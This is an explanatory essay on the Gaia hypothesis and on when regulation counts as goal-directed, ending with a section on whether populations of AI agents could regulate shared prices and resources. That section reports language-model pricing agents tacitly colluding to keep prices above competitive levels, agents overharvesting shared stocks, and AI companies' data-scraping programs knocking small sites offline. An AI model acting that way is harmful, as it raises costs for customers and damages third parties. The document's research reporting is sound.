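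In his 2013 book *On Gaia*, Tyrrell concluded that parts of the hypothesis are correct but the whole is not. He accepted that life and its environment shape each other, but he treated this idea as a rival to Gaia, whereas Kirchner had listed it as a version of Gaia. Tyrrell thought it unlikely that living planets tend to regulate themselves.

Wilkinson (2014), in a review also titled *On Gaia*, agreed with much of the detail but not with the verdict. He compared the Earth to an old shower whose temperature fluctuates but whose imperfect control is still far better than none. He also distinguished "lucky Gaia", in which a planet happens to acquire stabilising feedbacks, from "probable Gaia", in which planets with abundant life tend to acquire them. He guessed that probable Gaia is at least partly true. Even if it is false, he argued, the Earth must be Gaian to some degree, because life strongly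 affects its environment and that environment has stayed habitable for billions of years.

That last step does not follow because, as Kirchner argued, a climate may be stable regardless of what organisms do. Life would also have survived if organisms had repeatedly disturbed the climate and weathering had repeatedly restored it.

### Luck and observer selection

Earth could have stayed habitable for three billion years by luck, even if such luck is very rare. Suppose that only one suitable planet in a million stays habitable long enough for intelligent life to evolve. Our galaxy has billions of suitable planets, so thousands would still succeed. Any intelligent observers in the galaxy would live on one of those thousands, and if they studied their planet's history they would find an unbroken habitable past. This is *observer selection*, the bias that arises because observers can exist only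 where conditions stayed habitable. Because of it, we cannot tell from Earth's survival alone whether that survival was likely.

Astronomers often discuss this bias, but Tyrrell writes in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that Earth scientists almost never do. He recalls being "shot down" at a meeting for suggesting that chance might have been involved, and his simulation of 2020 was partly a response. It follows one variable, a planet's surface temperature *T*, which changes over time *t* at the rate

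d*T*/d*t* = *f*(*T*) + *φt*

The function *f*(*T*) is the rate at which the planet's feedbacks warm or cool it at each temperature, and *φ* sets a slow trend from influences such as a brightening star. For each planet, Tyrrell's program drew a random value of *f* at each of 2 to 20 temperatures in the range −10 to 60 °C and joined the values with straight lines. As in Dyke and Weaver's model, the planet has a stable temperature wherever *f* changes from positive to negative as the temperature rises.

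Random shocks represented events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. Over three billion years, an average planet would receive about 12,000 shocks of around 2 degrees, 220 of around 8 degrees, and two or three of around 32 degrees. A planet counted as a success if it stayed between −10 and 60 °C for the whole period.

Tyrrell generated 100,000 planets and ran each 100 times, with new shocks and a new starting temperature every time. The planet stayed habitable in about 1.45 per cent of the runs. Of the 100,000 planets, 8,710 stayed habitable at least once, and only one did so every time. The magazine Eos reports that more than half of those 8,710 stayed habitable in fewer than 10 of their 100 runs. If luck alone had decided the outcome, about 77,000 planets would have stayed habitable at least once. If feedbacks alone had decided it, 1,450 planets would have stayed habitable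 every time and the others never.

A planet that succeeded on its first run had a 39 per cent chance of succeeding on another, compared with 1.45 per cent for a planet chosen at random. One success is therefore good evidence that a planet has helpful feedbacks, although a second run would still usually fail. Tyrrell compares the Earth with these planets because it has succeeded on its only run.

Tyrrell gave his planets both fixed feedbacks and random shocks, so it is unsurprising that both affected the outcome. That finding held in all 37 variants of the model, but the success rates differed greatly, so 39 per cent is not an estimate of the Earth's chances. Random feedbacks may also make planets look less stable than they are. If rock weathers on most wet planets as it does on Earth, many of them start with a feedback that stabilises their temperature. Because *f* combines all of a planet's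 feedbacks, the simulation can show that luck mattered but not how much life and rock chemistry each contributed.

### What evidence could separate the explanations

Observers could exist on a planet that stayed habitable even if its temperature didn't keep recovering from small disturbances, so the damping that Arnscheidt and Rothman found is evidence for feedback despite observer selection. To tell whether the feedback came from rock or from life, geologists would need to compare recoveries before and after major biological changes, such as the spread of plants on land. Similar recovery speeds under very different organisms would favour rock chemistry.

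Other planets could provide a larger sample. If weathering regulates the climate of rocky planets in general, planets farther from their stars should have more carbon dioxide because they receive less light, whether or not they have life. Astronomers would have to include frozen and overheated planets in the comparison, because among temperate planets alone, the more distant ones would have a stronger greenhouse effect whatever its cause.

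Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues calculated how the Earth and its lifeless twin would appear to the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope NASA is planning. Both spectra show water vapour and carbon dioxide. Only the living Earth's spectrum also shows ozone, oxygen and a weak trace of methane. If many planets were temperate but lifeless, life could not be necessary for a habitable climate. But a lack of oxygen would not prove a planet lifeless, because the Earth had life for about a billion years before oxygen became common in its air.

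Comparing the climates of living and lifeless planets could also mislead. A planet whose climate becomes uninhabitable loses its life, and may then look like one that never had any. Living planets would therefore appear to have steadier climates even if life did nothing to steady them. Lenton's proposal to look for life near the inner edge of the habitable zone partly avoids this problem, if weathering alone could not keep a planet cool there.

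Tyrrell predicts that most planets that first look like Earth's twins will prove uninhabitable. If he is right, habitability is easy to lose, but a lifeless planet could have lost it through bad luck, a lack of fresh rock or the effects of its own organisms. Wilkinson suggests that a handful of planets with life might be enough to reveal a strong stabilising effect, but that detecting a weak one could require hundreds.

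## When regulation counts as pursuing a goal

Lovelock first described life as controlling the planet to suit its needs, and later as part of a system that regulates itself without aiming at anything. A steady climate fits both descriptions, so choosing between them requires knowing what else a planet would need to count as pursuing a goal.

Philosophers and engineers have given several answers to the question of when regulation counts as pursuing a goal, and four cases help to compare them. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. A thermostat switches on a boiler when a room gets too cold. Daisyworld stays between 20 and 25 °C while its star becomes 50 per cent brighter. A person keeps a house warm in winter. Most people would say that only the person has a goal, but it is hard to explain why.

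### Returning to the same state

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, founders of cybernetics, tried to define purpose by what an object does, without looking inside it. Their paper *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) calls behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition. Purposeful behaviour is also "teleological" if negative feedback controls it, so that the gap between the present state and the goal determines what the object does next. A torpedo that steers by signals from its target meets both definitions. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, even though somebody built the clock for a purpose, because its movement has no final condition to reach.

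The thermostat passes this test, and so does the person, who can also act on a prediction, for instance by lighting the stove in the afternoon after hearing a forecast of frost. The marble fails because Rosenblueth and colleagues required the object to supply the energy for its behaviour. Daisyworld is harder to classify because its feedback is negative, but the daisies only absorb or reflect energy from the star. They resemble a bird soaring on the wind, one of the 1943 examples of passive behaviour.

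Later accounts dropped the energy requirement. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), the biologist Daniel McShea first argued that thermostats, torpedoes, foraging animals and evolution share an organisation in which something moves within a larger structure that directs it. His "field theory" takes two marks of goal-directedness from earlier philosophers. *Persistence* is returning to a path after being knocked off it, and *plasticity* is finding that path from different starting points. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, give the example of a sea turtle that finds the beach where it hatched by using the Earth's magnetic field, which can redirect the turtle wherever it drifts.

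*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) states explicitly that the theory requires no intention. The theory also allows for degrees of goal-directedness. Babcock and McShea accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally.

Daisyworld shows persistence, because its temperature recovers after half the daisies die, and plasticity, because many mixtures of daisies lead to the same temperature. It fits the rest of field theory less well, because daisies help create the temperature that determines which of them spread, whereas a turtle doesn't alter the Earth's magnetic field. A project described by the John Templeton Foundation, with McShea as a co-investigator, aims to combine field theory with Doolittle's ideas about chemical cycles and allows for influence in both directions between a climatic "field" and the cycles within it. That change lets the theory cover Daisyworld but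 makes guidance by a field hard to distinguish from ordinary feedback.

In *The ground of optimization*, AI safety researcher Alex Flint considers the whole system, without separating the guide from what it guides. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the bottle and cap are not an optimizing system, because spilled water has no tendency to return. The marble and its bowl, the thermostat and its room, Daisyworld, and the person and the house are all optimizing systems.

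Flint then compares such systems in three respects:

- *Robustness* is the range and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb.
- *Duality* is how clearly one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on.
- *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change could direct the system to a different target.

A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, and changing a few numbers in the robot's memory would make it move the vase somewhere else. A tree can regrow from a stump, but no single part controls the regrowth, and giving the tree leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. Daisyworld is more like the tree. Flint counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, a narrower class that includes a robot whose goal is to move a ball to a particular place.

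Critics usually object that such definitions include too much. *Defining optimization* describes systems that only settle into a stable state as "boring optimization", since people usually care about optimization because it achieves something unusual or impressive. A broad definition is adequate for describing regulation. But we cannot use a definition that includes the marble to determine whether a planet has a goal in the way that a person does.

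### What selection explains

Dawkins took a much stricter view. As Meynell and Lopez report, he thought it almost meaningless to speak of a feature's function unless natural selection had shaped the feature. On this view, the heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped well helped our ancestors leave offspring. The biologist Ernst Mayr similarly called a process "teleonomic" if it follows a programme, such as a genetic one, that evolved by natural selection and specifies an end point.

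The marble has no function by this standard, and the thermostat has one only if design can replace selection. On Daisyworld, the daisies' colours have functions, but the planet's steady temperature is a by-product. By Hermida and Okasha's reasoning, the temperature cannot acquire a function without selection among planets.

Human behaviour is a problem for an account of goals based on past selection. Phoning a heating engineer is a much clearer case of pursuing a goal than shivering is, but only shivering evolved to keep people warm. A heart also has an evolved function, yet it cannot look for another way to move blood if a valve fails. Past selection can explain why something exists without explaining how it will respond to an obstacle.

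Some philosophers still defend functional language for Gaia. Nunes Neto and El-Hani (2006), in *Gaia, teleologia e função*, argue that Lovelock rejected teleology because he mistook it for conscious intention. They draw on the biologist Francisco Ayala, who distinguished deliberate action from self-regulation, as in a thermostat, and from organs that evolved to do a job. With this distinction, one can ask what a gas contributes to regulating the planet without supposing that anything intended it. They add that Lovelock could not avoid teleology by calling regulation "emergent", because a property can be both emergent and teleological.

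Their main example is the proposed feedback between plankton and clouds. Asking what dimethyl sulphide does for the climate was useful because it opened a new field of research, even though most later evidence went against the proposed answer. But a question can be useful even if its assumption is false, so the example does not show that the gas has a function.

Another approach bases goals on self-maintenance instead of ancestry. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop it for organisms that sense and move. If one extends the idea to the four cases, Daisyworld has a stronger claim to pursuing a goal than the thermostat. The daisies keep their planet fit for daisies by cooling it, so the regulation helps preserve the things that produce it, whereas a thermostat does nothing to maintain itself.

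### Whether a regulator needs a model

Pursuing a goal may require an internal model of the thing being controlled, just as a person who heats a house knows something about houses. Ashby, who built the homeostat, and Conant seemed to prove this in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), but their result, known as the good regulator theorem, is more limited than the title implies.

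They treated a regulator as optimal if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, as measured by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all the outcomes. *H* is zero if the outcome never varies. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator has a fixed response to each state of the system.

Suppose that half of nights are cold and half are mild, and that a heater has a high and a low setting. The house reaches 20 °C with high heat on a cold night or low heat on a mild one, but only 10 °C with low heat on a cold night. If the heater is always low on mild nights and high on only 60 per cent of cold ones, the house is at 20 °C on 80 per cent of nights and at 10 °C on the rest. The entropy of its temperature, *H*, is then 0.72 bits. Using high heat on more of the cold nights would make 20 °C more common and lower *H*, so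 this heater is not optimal.

The general proof works the same way. If a regulator sometimes gets different outcomes from the same state, shifting some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator must therefore get a single outcome from each state. If several responses lead to that outcome, the regulator needs only one of them. Discarding the others leaves a fixed rule, which in the example is high heat on cold nights and low heat on mild ones.

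That rule is the "model". It need not represent walls, draughts or how heat escapes, and it could even prescribe the same response in every state. Under the theorem, a house that stays at exactly 5 °C all winter is as well regulated as one that stays at 20 °C, because both have the same entropy. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, although they called these "unnecessarily complex".

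The researcher John Wentworth, quoted in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, wrote that the theorem might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still accepts the broad reading that regulation requires an internal model. It attributes such a model to the thermostat but denies that this makes the thermostat conscious.

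Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, suggest Daisyworld as a possible good regulator. The suggestion has some merit, because while both colours survive, each level of brightness produces a different mixture of daisies, so one could work out the star's brightness from the mixture. But the 1970 good regulator theorem concerns optimal regulators, and Daisyworld is not one. With the 1983 values, other mixtures of the same daisies would hold the planet at exactly 22.5 °C at both 0.8 and 1.2 times the star's standard brightness, but with the mixtures that actually grow, the temperature falls by 4.5 degrees as the star brightens from the lower level to the higher.

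Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers all good regulators, including imperfect ones, by changing what "model" means. An observer first chooses a range of acceptable conditions, such as a room between 19 and 25 °C. A system is a good regulator if it has at least one starting condition from which it will never leave that range. The observer can treat the states of the surroundings that are compatible with each state of the regulator as what the regulator "believes" in that state. For example, if a heater is on only when the room is below 21 °C, the observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is below 21 °C. Virgo and colleagues showed that the observer can always choose these beliefs so that they change consistently with the regulator's actions and the signals it receives.

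This generality means that some models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes, and neither does a bowl's "belief" about the marble it holds. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the earlier conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must start by building a model.

They also emphasise that the observer chooses the goal. Weber points out in *On homeostasis in Daisyworld* that the model's assumptions make local temperatures independent of incoming sunlight, but not the planet's average temperature, so the average is not the most obvious choice. Nothing on Daisyworld makes the average the goal, although an observer interested in climate would still choose it.

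### Blocking the usual route

The accounts based on returning to the same state mainly test what happens when something disturbs the regulated variable. Blocking the usual means of correcting it is a more revealing test. Flint imagines a ball rolling down the side of a valley until a barrier stops it. An intelligent robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier.

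The thermostat does no better than the ball. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat leaves its switch closed and the room goes cold, even if there is an electric heater in the corner. A person would plug in the heater, light a fire, close the shutters or call an engineer. These actions have little in common except that each should warm the room.

When Daisyworld's sun is at 1.2 times its standard brightness, white daisies cover 58 per cent of the surface and the planet is at 20 °C. If all the white daisies are removed and no new ones can appear, the planet heats to about 45 °C, and the remaining black daisies, at about 49 °C, die out. Their loss makes the ground paler, so the planet cools slightly. It then stays near 41 °C, and no process in the model searches for another way to cool it.

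The planet recovers far better from a disturbance that does not wipe out its means of cooling. If one white daisy in a hundred survives, the white daisies will dwindle at first, then spread again and cool the planet once the black ones have died back.

Removing the white daisies arguably destroys part of the regulator, which is more like injuring the person than breaking the boiler. A gentler test leaves every daisy in place but covers the white petals with dust, so that they reflect no more light than bare ground. As before, all the daisies die and the temperature settles near 41 °C, because the white daisies can no longer cool themselves or the planet.

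It may also seem unfair to expect the planet to find another route when the model doesn't contain one, so suppose that a few seeds of a slightly darker daisy, which reflects 70 per cent of the light, are lying on the bare ground. These daisies would be just cool enough to spread, and they would cool the planet as they did so. Daisies that instead cooled the whole planet with a gas, at some disadvantage to themselves and with no local benefit, would be too hot to start spreading. Daisyworld can use a new route if every step helps the daisies that take it. A person, by contrast, can choose a route because of where it leads, even if the first steps are expensive and make the house colder for a while.

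Finding another route doesn't always require foresight. Ashby's homeostat could do this by rewiring itself at random, and in versions of Daisyworld where the daisies' colour mutates, mutation can sometimes replace a lost colour. Both search by trial and error, but the homeostat starts searching because a variable has left its limits and stops when that variable is back within them, whereas mutation continues whatever the temperature.

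### No stored target

The homeostat's limits and the thermostat's setting are stored targets. Part of each machine holds a value, and the machine acts on the difference between that value and the present state. Someone can turn the thermostat's dial from 18 to 21 °C without changing the boiler, the walls or anything else.

As Lovelock pointed out, Daisyworld has no such set point. The planet cools as its star brightens, which suggests this but doesn't prove it, because a simple thermostat also lets the temperature drift a little. The planet with only black daisies is better evidence. Even under a dim star, it settles seven degrees above 22.5 °C, the daisies' best temperature. If 22.5 °C were a target, this gap would be a persistent error, but nothing in the model detects it or acts to reduce it.

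The temperature at which the planet settles depends on the temperatures the daisies can tolerate. Weber and Robinson, in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, call the temperature at which daisies grow best a "set point", and changing it does change the planet's temperature. If both colours grew best at 27.5 °C, the planet under a star of standard brightness would settle at 27.6 °C instead of 21.8 °C. But this would require changing the physiology of every daisy, just as one would have to change the genes in every cell of Flint's tree.

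### Differences that predict behaviour

People can reasonably disagree about whether Daisyworld is goal-directed. It is on accounts where a system only has to return to the same state. If the system must also find another route to that state when one is blocked, Daisyworld does not qualify, except in the limited way that selection allows. Which of these abilities a system has matters more than whether it is called goal-directed.

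| | Marble in a bowl | Thermostat | Daisyworld | Person heating a house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers from a small disturbance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a target that can change while the rest stays the same | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can act before the regulated variable changes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can find another route | No | No | Only if each step benefits the individual daisies | Yes |
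| Helps to maintain itself | No | No | Yes | Yes |

These abilities do not form a hierarchy in which each requires the one below. Conant and Ashby describe a cow whose nervous system responds to icy air on the skin before the blood has cooled. The cow acts in advance, though nobody would suppose it has made a plan. A thermostat with an outdoor sensor could also act in advance, yet have no other way to provide heat if the boiler failed.

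Each ability has different implications for how to change the outcome. One can make a house cooler by turning down the thermostat or asking the person to put up with 16 °C, but Daisyworld has no setting to adjust and cannot respond to a request. Overheating Daisyworld would require disabling only one mechanism, whereas keeping the person cold would require anticipating their use of the electric heater, the fire and the shutters.

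Because of this difference, an observer can predict that the person's house will probably be warm tomorrow without knowing how they will heat it. Predicting Daisyworld's temperature depends on knowing how the daisies respond to it, because the temperature will stay steady only while that particular feedback works.

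## Whether large populations of AI systems could regulate outcomes nobody chose

The feedback that steadies Daisyworld needs many individuals whose side effects add up, and a process that makes some of them more common and others rarer depending on the combined effect. The individuals don't have to be alive. Companies now run large numbers of *AI agents*, programs that use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) to act for people with little supervision. These agents change prices and the load on shared machines as they buy, sell and compute, so a population of them might hold a variable such as a price steady even though nobody told them to.

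The table of conditions from the altered Daisyworlds suggests these questions about a population of AI agents. Do the agents' side effects change a shared variable? Does that variable affect which agents people copy, keep running or switch off? Do the effects fall on the agents that cause them, or on the operators who pay for those agents? Are the agents varied enough for the mix to shift, and is their adaptation limited enough that the variable still affects them?

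### The price of computing

Suppose a unit of computing costs 0.01 times the total number of units in use, because heavier demand brings more expensive machines into service. Each agent uses one unit and earns 5 for its operator. Operators add agents while the agents are profitable and switch them off when they lose money. With 100 agents, the price is 1 and each agent makes a profit of 4, so operators add more. They stop at 500 agents, when the price reaches 5 and profit falls to zero.

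Suppose that a weather service starts using 200 units. The price jumps to 7, every agent loses 2, and operators switch agents off until 300 are left. Total use returns to 500 units and the price returns to 5, although nobody chose 5 as a target. The forcing, which would otherwise have raised the price by 2, has no lasting effect. This is better regulation than the thermostat provided in the heated room.

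This is rein control with a single rein, because agents can raise the price by being present but can lower it only by leaving. The table shows where the price settles under some other conditions.

| Conditions | Agents | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 500 | 5 |
| Outsiders use 200 units | 300 | 5 |
| Outsiders use 600 units | 0 | 6 |
| Agents alone, paying a tenth of the price | 5,000 | 50 |
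| Agents alone, each needing half a unit | 2,000 | 10 |

In the third row, outsiders have driven out every agent, so none are left to offset further demand. In the fourth, a subsidy covers nine-tenths of the operators' bills, and they keep adding agents until their tenth of the price is 5, which makes the full price 50. If the weather service then arrives without a subsidy, it pays 50 for each unit. The population still regulates the price exactly, but everyone else pays ten times as much, because the level depends on what the operators themselves pay rather than on what is good for others.

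The last row shows the effect of adaptation. When engineers halve the computing an agent needs, its operator can tolerate twice the price, so the price doubles. Repeated improvements would let the price drift upwards, as the temperature did when daisies could adapt to heat.

A small change can also reverse the feedback. Suppose agents sell services to one another, so that each new agent raises every other agent's earnings by 0.02 but raises the price by only 0.01. Growth then makes further growth more profitable, and the population expands until something else stops it.

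The speed of the response also matters. Suppose that each week operators together remove 50 agents for each unit of loss per agent, or add 50 for each unit of profit. After the weather service arrives, the price falls from 7 to 6, then to 5.5 and 5.25. If they instead add or remove 250 agents per unit, they switch off all 500 in the first week and the price drops to 2. They then start 750, which raises the price to 9.5, and switch those off too, so the price keeps swinging between 2 and 9.5.

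### Prices that agents set themselves

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran an experiment in which two language model agents set prices for rival firms. In each period, each agent saw both firms' recent prices and its own firm's sales and profit, then set a new price. Each agent was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no hint that it should collude, and the agents could communicate only through prices.

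The experiment used two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods for each. Prices settled above the competitive level under both sets. At the competitive level, neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by charging less. Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and the 1.92 that a monopolist owning both firms would have charged.

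Some evidence suggests that the agents held their prices near these levels. With the profit-focused instructions, an agent's price tended to deviate from its usual level by 48 per cent of its own previous deviation plus 10 per cent of its rival's. If those figures hold for larger changes, a price cut by both firms would shrink to 59 per cent of its size after one period and 7 per cent after five. But the figures come from the ordinary ups and downs of each run. Prices also stayed high when Fish and colleagues added random shocks to demand, but the shocks were small and would change sales by less than 4 per cent at a price of 1.80. The price has clearly settled, but a recovery after a large, forced price cut would be much better evidence of regulation.

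The experiment also fixed the number of sellers. In an open market, high profits would attract new firms, which might bring the price down. Here the price couldn't affect which agents stayed in business, so any regulation had to come from the agents' own decisions.

Pricing programs can also amplify a disturbance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, mention two simple programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. If one seller always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25 per cent more than the first, each round raises the price by about 24 per cent. The survey's more serious example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded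 that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but didn't cause it.

### Who bears the cost

Experiments on shared resources mostly show agents failing to regulate. The best known is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents harvest a common stock, such as fish in a lake. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes one version, in which the lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Whatever the agents leave behind doubles before the next round, up to that limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

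Agents that together take 50 units a round can continue indefinitely. If they take 51, the stock at the start of each round falls from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38, and the sixth harvest wipes it out. The lake amplifies a small excess, so the agents have to supply the negative feedback by taking less as the stock falls. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource, and most of the others failed because they couldn't reason about the long-term consequences of their harvests.

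On Daisyworld, black daisies die back when they overheat the planet. GovSim lacks this feedback, because overfishing doesn't remove any agents until the stock is nearly gone. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation that could provide it. Agents on a grid use 1 unit of energy to stay still, 2 to move and 150 to reproduce, and they die when they run out. A population that overused its food would therefore shrink, and the food, which grows back over time, might then recover. The study, however, tested whether individual agents try to survive.

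Agents can also regulate a resource on purpose, through government. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could propose rules and vote on them, and the simulation enforced the results. This raised the survival rate of complete groups by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared under the harshest disturbance, when the fishery couldn't feed all five.

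*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Daisyworld by letting success determine which agents people use. Three language models wrote strategies for three games, some with a "collective" attitude and others with a "selfish" one. In the simulation, 512 users tended to copy the combination of model and attitude that earned more. After 2,000 generations, groups of four got 57 to 91 per cent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best, depending on the game. Groups of 64 got 4 to 23 per cent of the way, and selfish strategies dominated.

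One of the games shows why group size matters. A contributor gives up 1 unit to produce 2, which the whole group shares equally. The contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64, although the contribution is worth just as much to the group. The larger group resembles microbes that share a gas through the whole atmosphere. Small groups also benefit from the effect seen in the two ponds, because some happen to consist entirely of cooperators and do very well.

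In the large groups, the outcome stayed poor and the population mostly selfish, even though random changes introduced other models and attitudes in every generation. Willis and colleagues didn't test stronger disturbances, and their agents could choose between only two actions. Still, copying what works for individual users seems able to hold a shared outcome near its worst level.

Willis and colleagues cite a similar case outside simulations, in which AI companies' programs downloaded training data so aggressively that they knocked small code-hosting sites offline. Most of the harm fell on the sites, so the companies had little reason to stop. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among five agents that share a server and request more computing than it can supply. If an agent loses nothing by making a request, as when its operator doesn't pay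 for the computing, the agents won't stop at any level of use.

### Many copies of one model

The economist Brian Arthur devised a puzzle about a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol, which has 60 seats and is unpleasant when crowded. Each week, people predict the attendance from past weeks and go only if they expect room. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes attendance as self-correcting but never stable. After a quiet week more people expect room, and after a crowded one fewer do, so average attendance stays near capacity although nobody aims for that.

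This apparent regulation without a regulator depends on how people make their predictions. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) reports that the average matched the capacity as a by-product of the model's unbiased set of prediction rules, and that other sets can do worse. Critics made much the same complaint about Watson and Lovelock's choice of daisies.

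AI agents may be less varied than Arthur's drinkers. Hammond and colleagues expect many of them to run on a small number of similar models. Suppose 100 regulars each go to the bar with probability 0.6. If they decide independently, attendance averages 60 and is usually within about five of it. If one model makes the same decision for all of them, the average is still 60, but all 100 turn up on six nights in ten and nobody comes on the other four.

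Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied this difficulty with groups of ten agents. Each agent picked a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's numbers and were told only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 450 and each agent picks 40, the total is too low. Each agent then adds 10, which makes the total too high, so each subtracts 10. The group can oscillate indefinitely, although it would hit the target immediately if only five agents added 10.

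Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. Some agents had only the rules, some also had a character to play, and some had a character and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The last condition made groups more stable and gave their members more distinct roles, but the success rates didn't differ significantly. In 7,150 earlier runs, each extra member had reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. The odds increased by about half when the setting that makes the model's answers more random was raised from its lowest tested value to its highest. Some randomness probably helps because it keeps identical agents from all making the same correction.

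This experiment doesn't show groups regulating an outcome nobody chose, because it gave them a shared target. Each run also ended when they hit the target, so nobody could see whether they would have stayed there. Riedl also measured *synergy*, the information about a group's future that its members carry together but not separately. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the study as an example of testing for emergence instead of assuming it. But synergy isn't evidence of regulation, because the groups given only the rules showed strong synergy over time and still failed to settle.

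In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource without knowing its capacity or how many other agents there were. The experiment varied the mix of models, the agents' ability to learn, whether they formed tribes and how scarce the resource was. Overload almost vanished when the resource was abundant, but this isn't evidence of regulation, because there was little overload to prevent.

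A rise in capacity is a better test, because a population that regulates its resource use should use the extra capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents responded to the increase but left some of the new capacity unused, even though their information was correct. Part of the difficulty is spreading the agents across the available resources. If 100 agents choose at random among 100 services that can each serve one agent, about 37 services will be idle, and if they all choose the same service, 99 will be.

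### Conventions that resist change

Populations of AI agents can reach an agreement that nobody planned and then resist changes to it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population. Groups of 24 still agreed on a single letter, by about the fifteenth round for three of the four models tested. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

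This happens through positive feedback. A letter that becomes slightly more common produces more matches, and agents almost always repeat a letter that has just matched. The population can also favour a letter that its members don't favour individually. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents with no memory chose M 51 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third meeting they chose it about 56 per cent of the time. Testing a single agent would therefore not have revealed the group's bias.

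Ashery and colleagues then disturbed the agreement by adding agents that always used the other letter. Small minorities had little effect, but those above a certain size switched the whole population to their letter. This threshold ranged from 2 per cent of the population to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. One model's populations switched away from their weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

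The convention therefore withstands disturbance, but differently from the computing price. When outsiders use more computing, some agents leave, which makes room for them, whereas when outsiders use another letter, the majority keeps using its own until it is pushed into switching. This makes a convention more like a planet with two stable climates than a regulated variable. Its stability is also hard to predict from the outside, since populations that agree equally well can have very different breaking points.

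### Agents that can see the whole population

Unlike a daisy, which responds only to the temperature where it stands, an AI agent can read a forecast of total demand and act before the price changes. It can also take account of what other agents will do. This is the largest difference between the two kinds of population, and it doesn't always favour regulation.

Suppose the operators in the computing example let their agents coordinate. Competing agents drive the price up to 5 and make no profit, but if only 250 agents ran, the price would be 2.5 and they would earn 625 between them. When the weather service takes 200 units, the most profitable response is to cut the number of agents to 150, which limits the price to 3.5 instead of the 4.5 it would reach if they did nothing. Coordination therefore makes computing cheaper for everyone but offsets only half of the disturbance, whereas competition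 offset all of it.

In the pricing experiment, agents' beliefs about the whole market influenced the prices they set, and their expectations about rivals led to higher prices for customers. Fish and colleagues reset runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next prices were higher by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about as much.

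People also decide which models spread, and Hammond and colleagues compare the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to natural selection. But people can reject a model because it harms society, even if it serves its own user well. A developer can also replace every copy of a model in one update, while nothing on Daisyworld can change the colour of all the daisies at once. In principle, this lets people select for good effects on a whole population. However, they may simply copy whatever earns most, as the users did in the simulation by Willis and colleagues.

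The choice of model can greatly affect how much a population of agents cooperates. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time, GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent.

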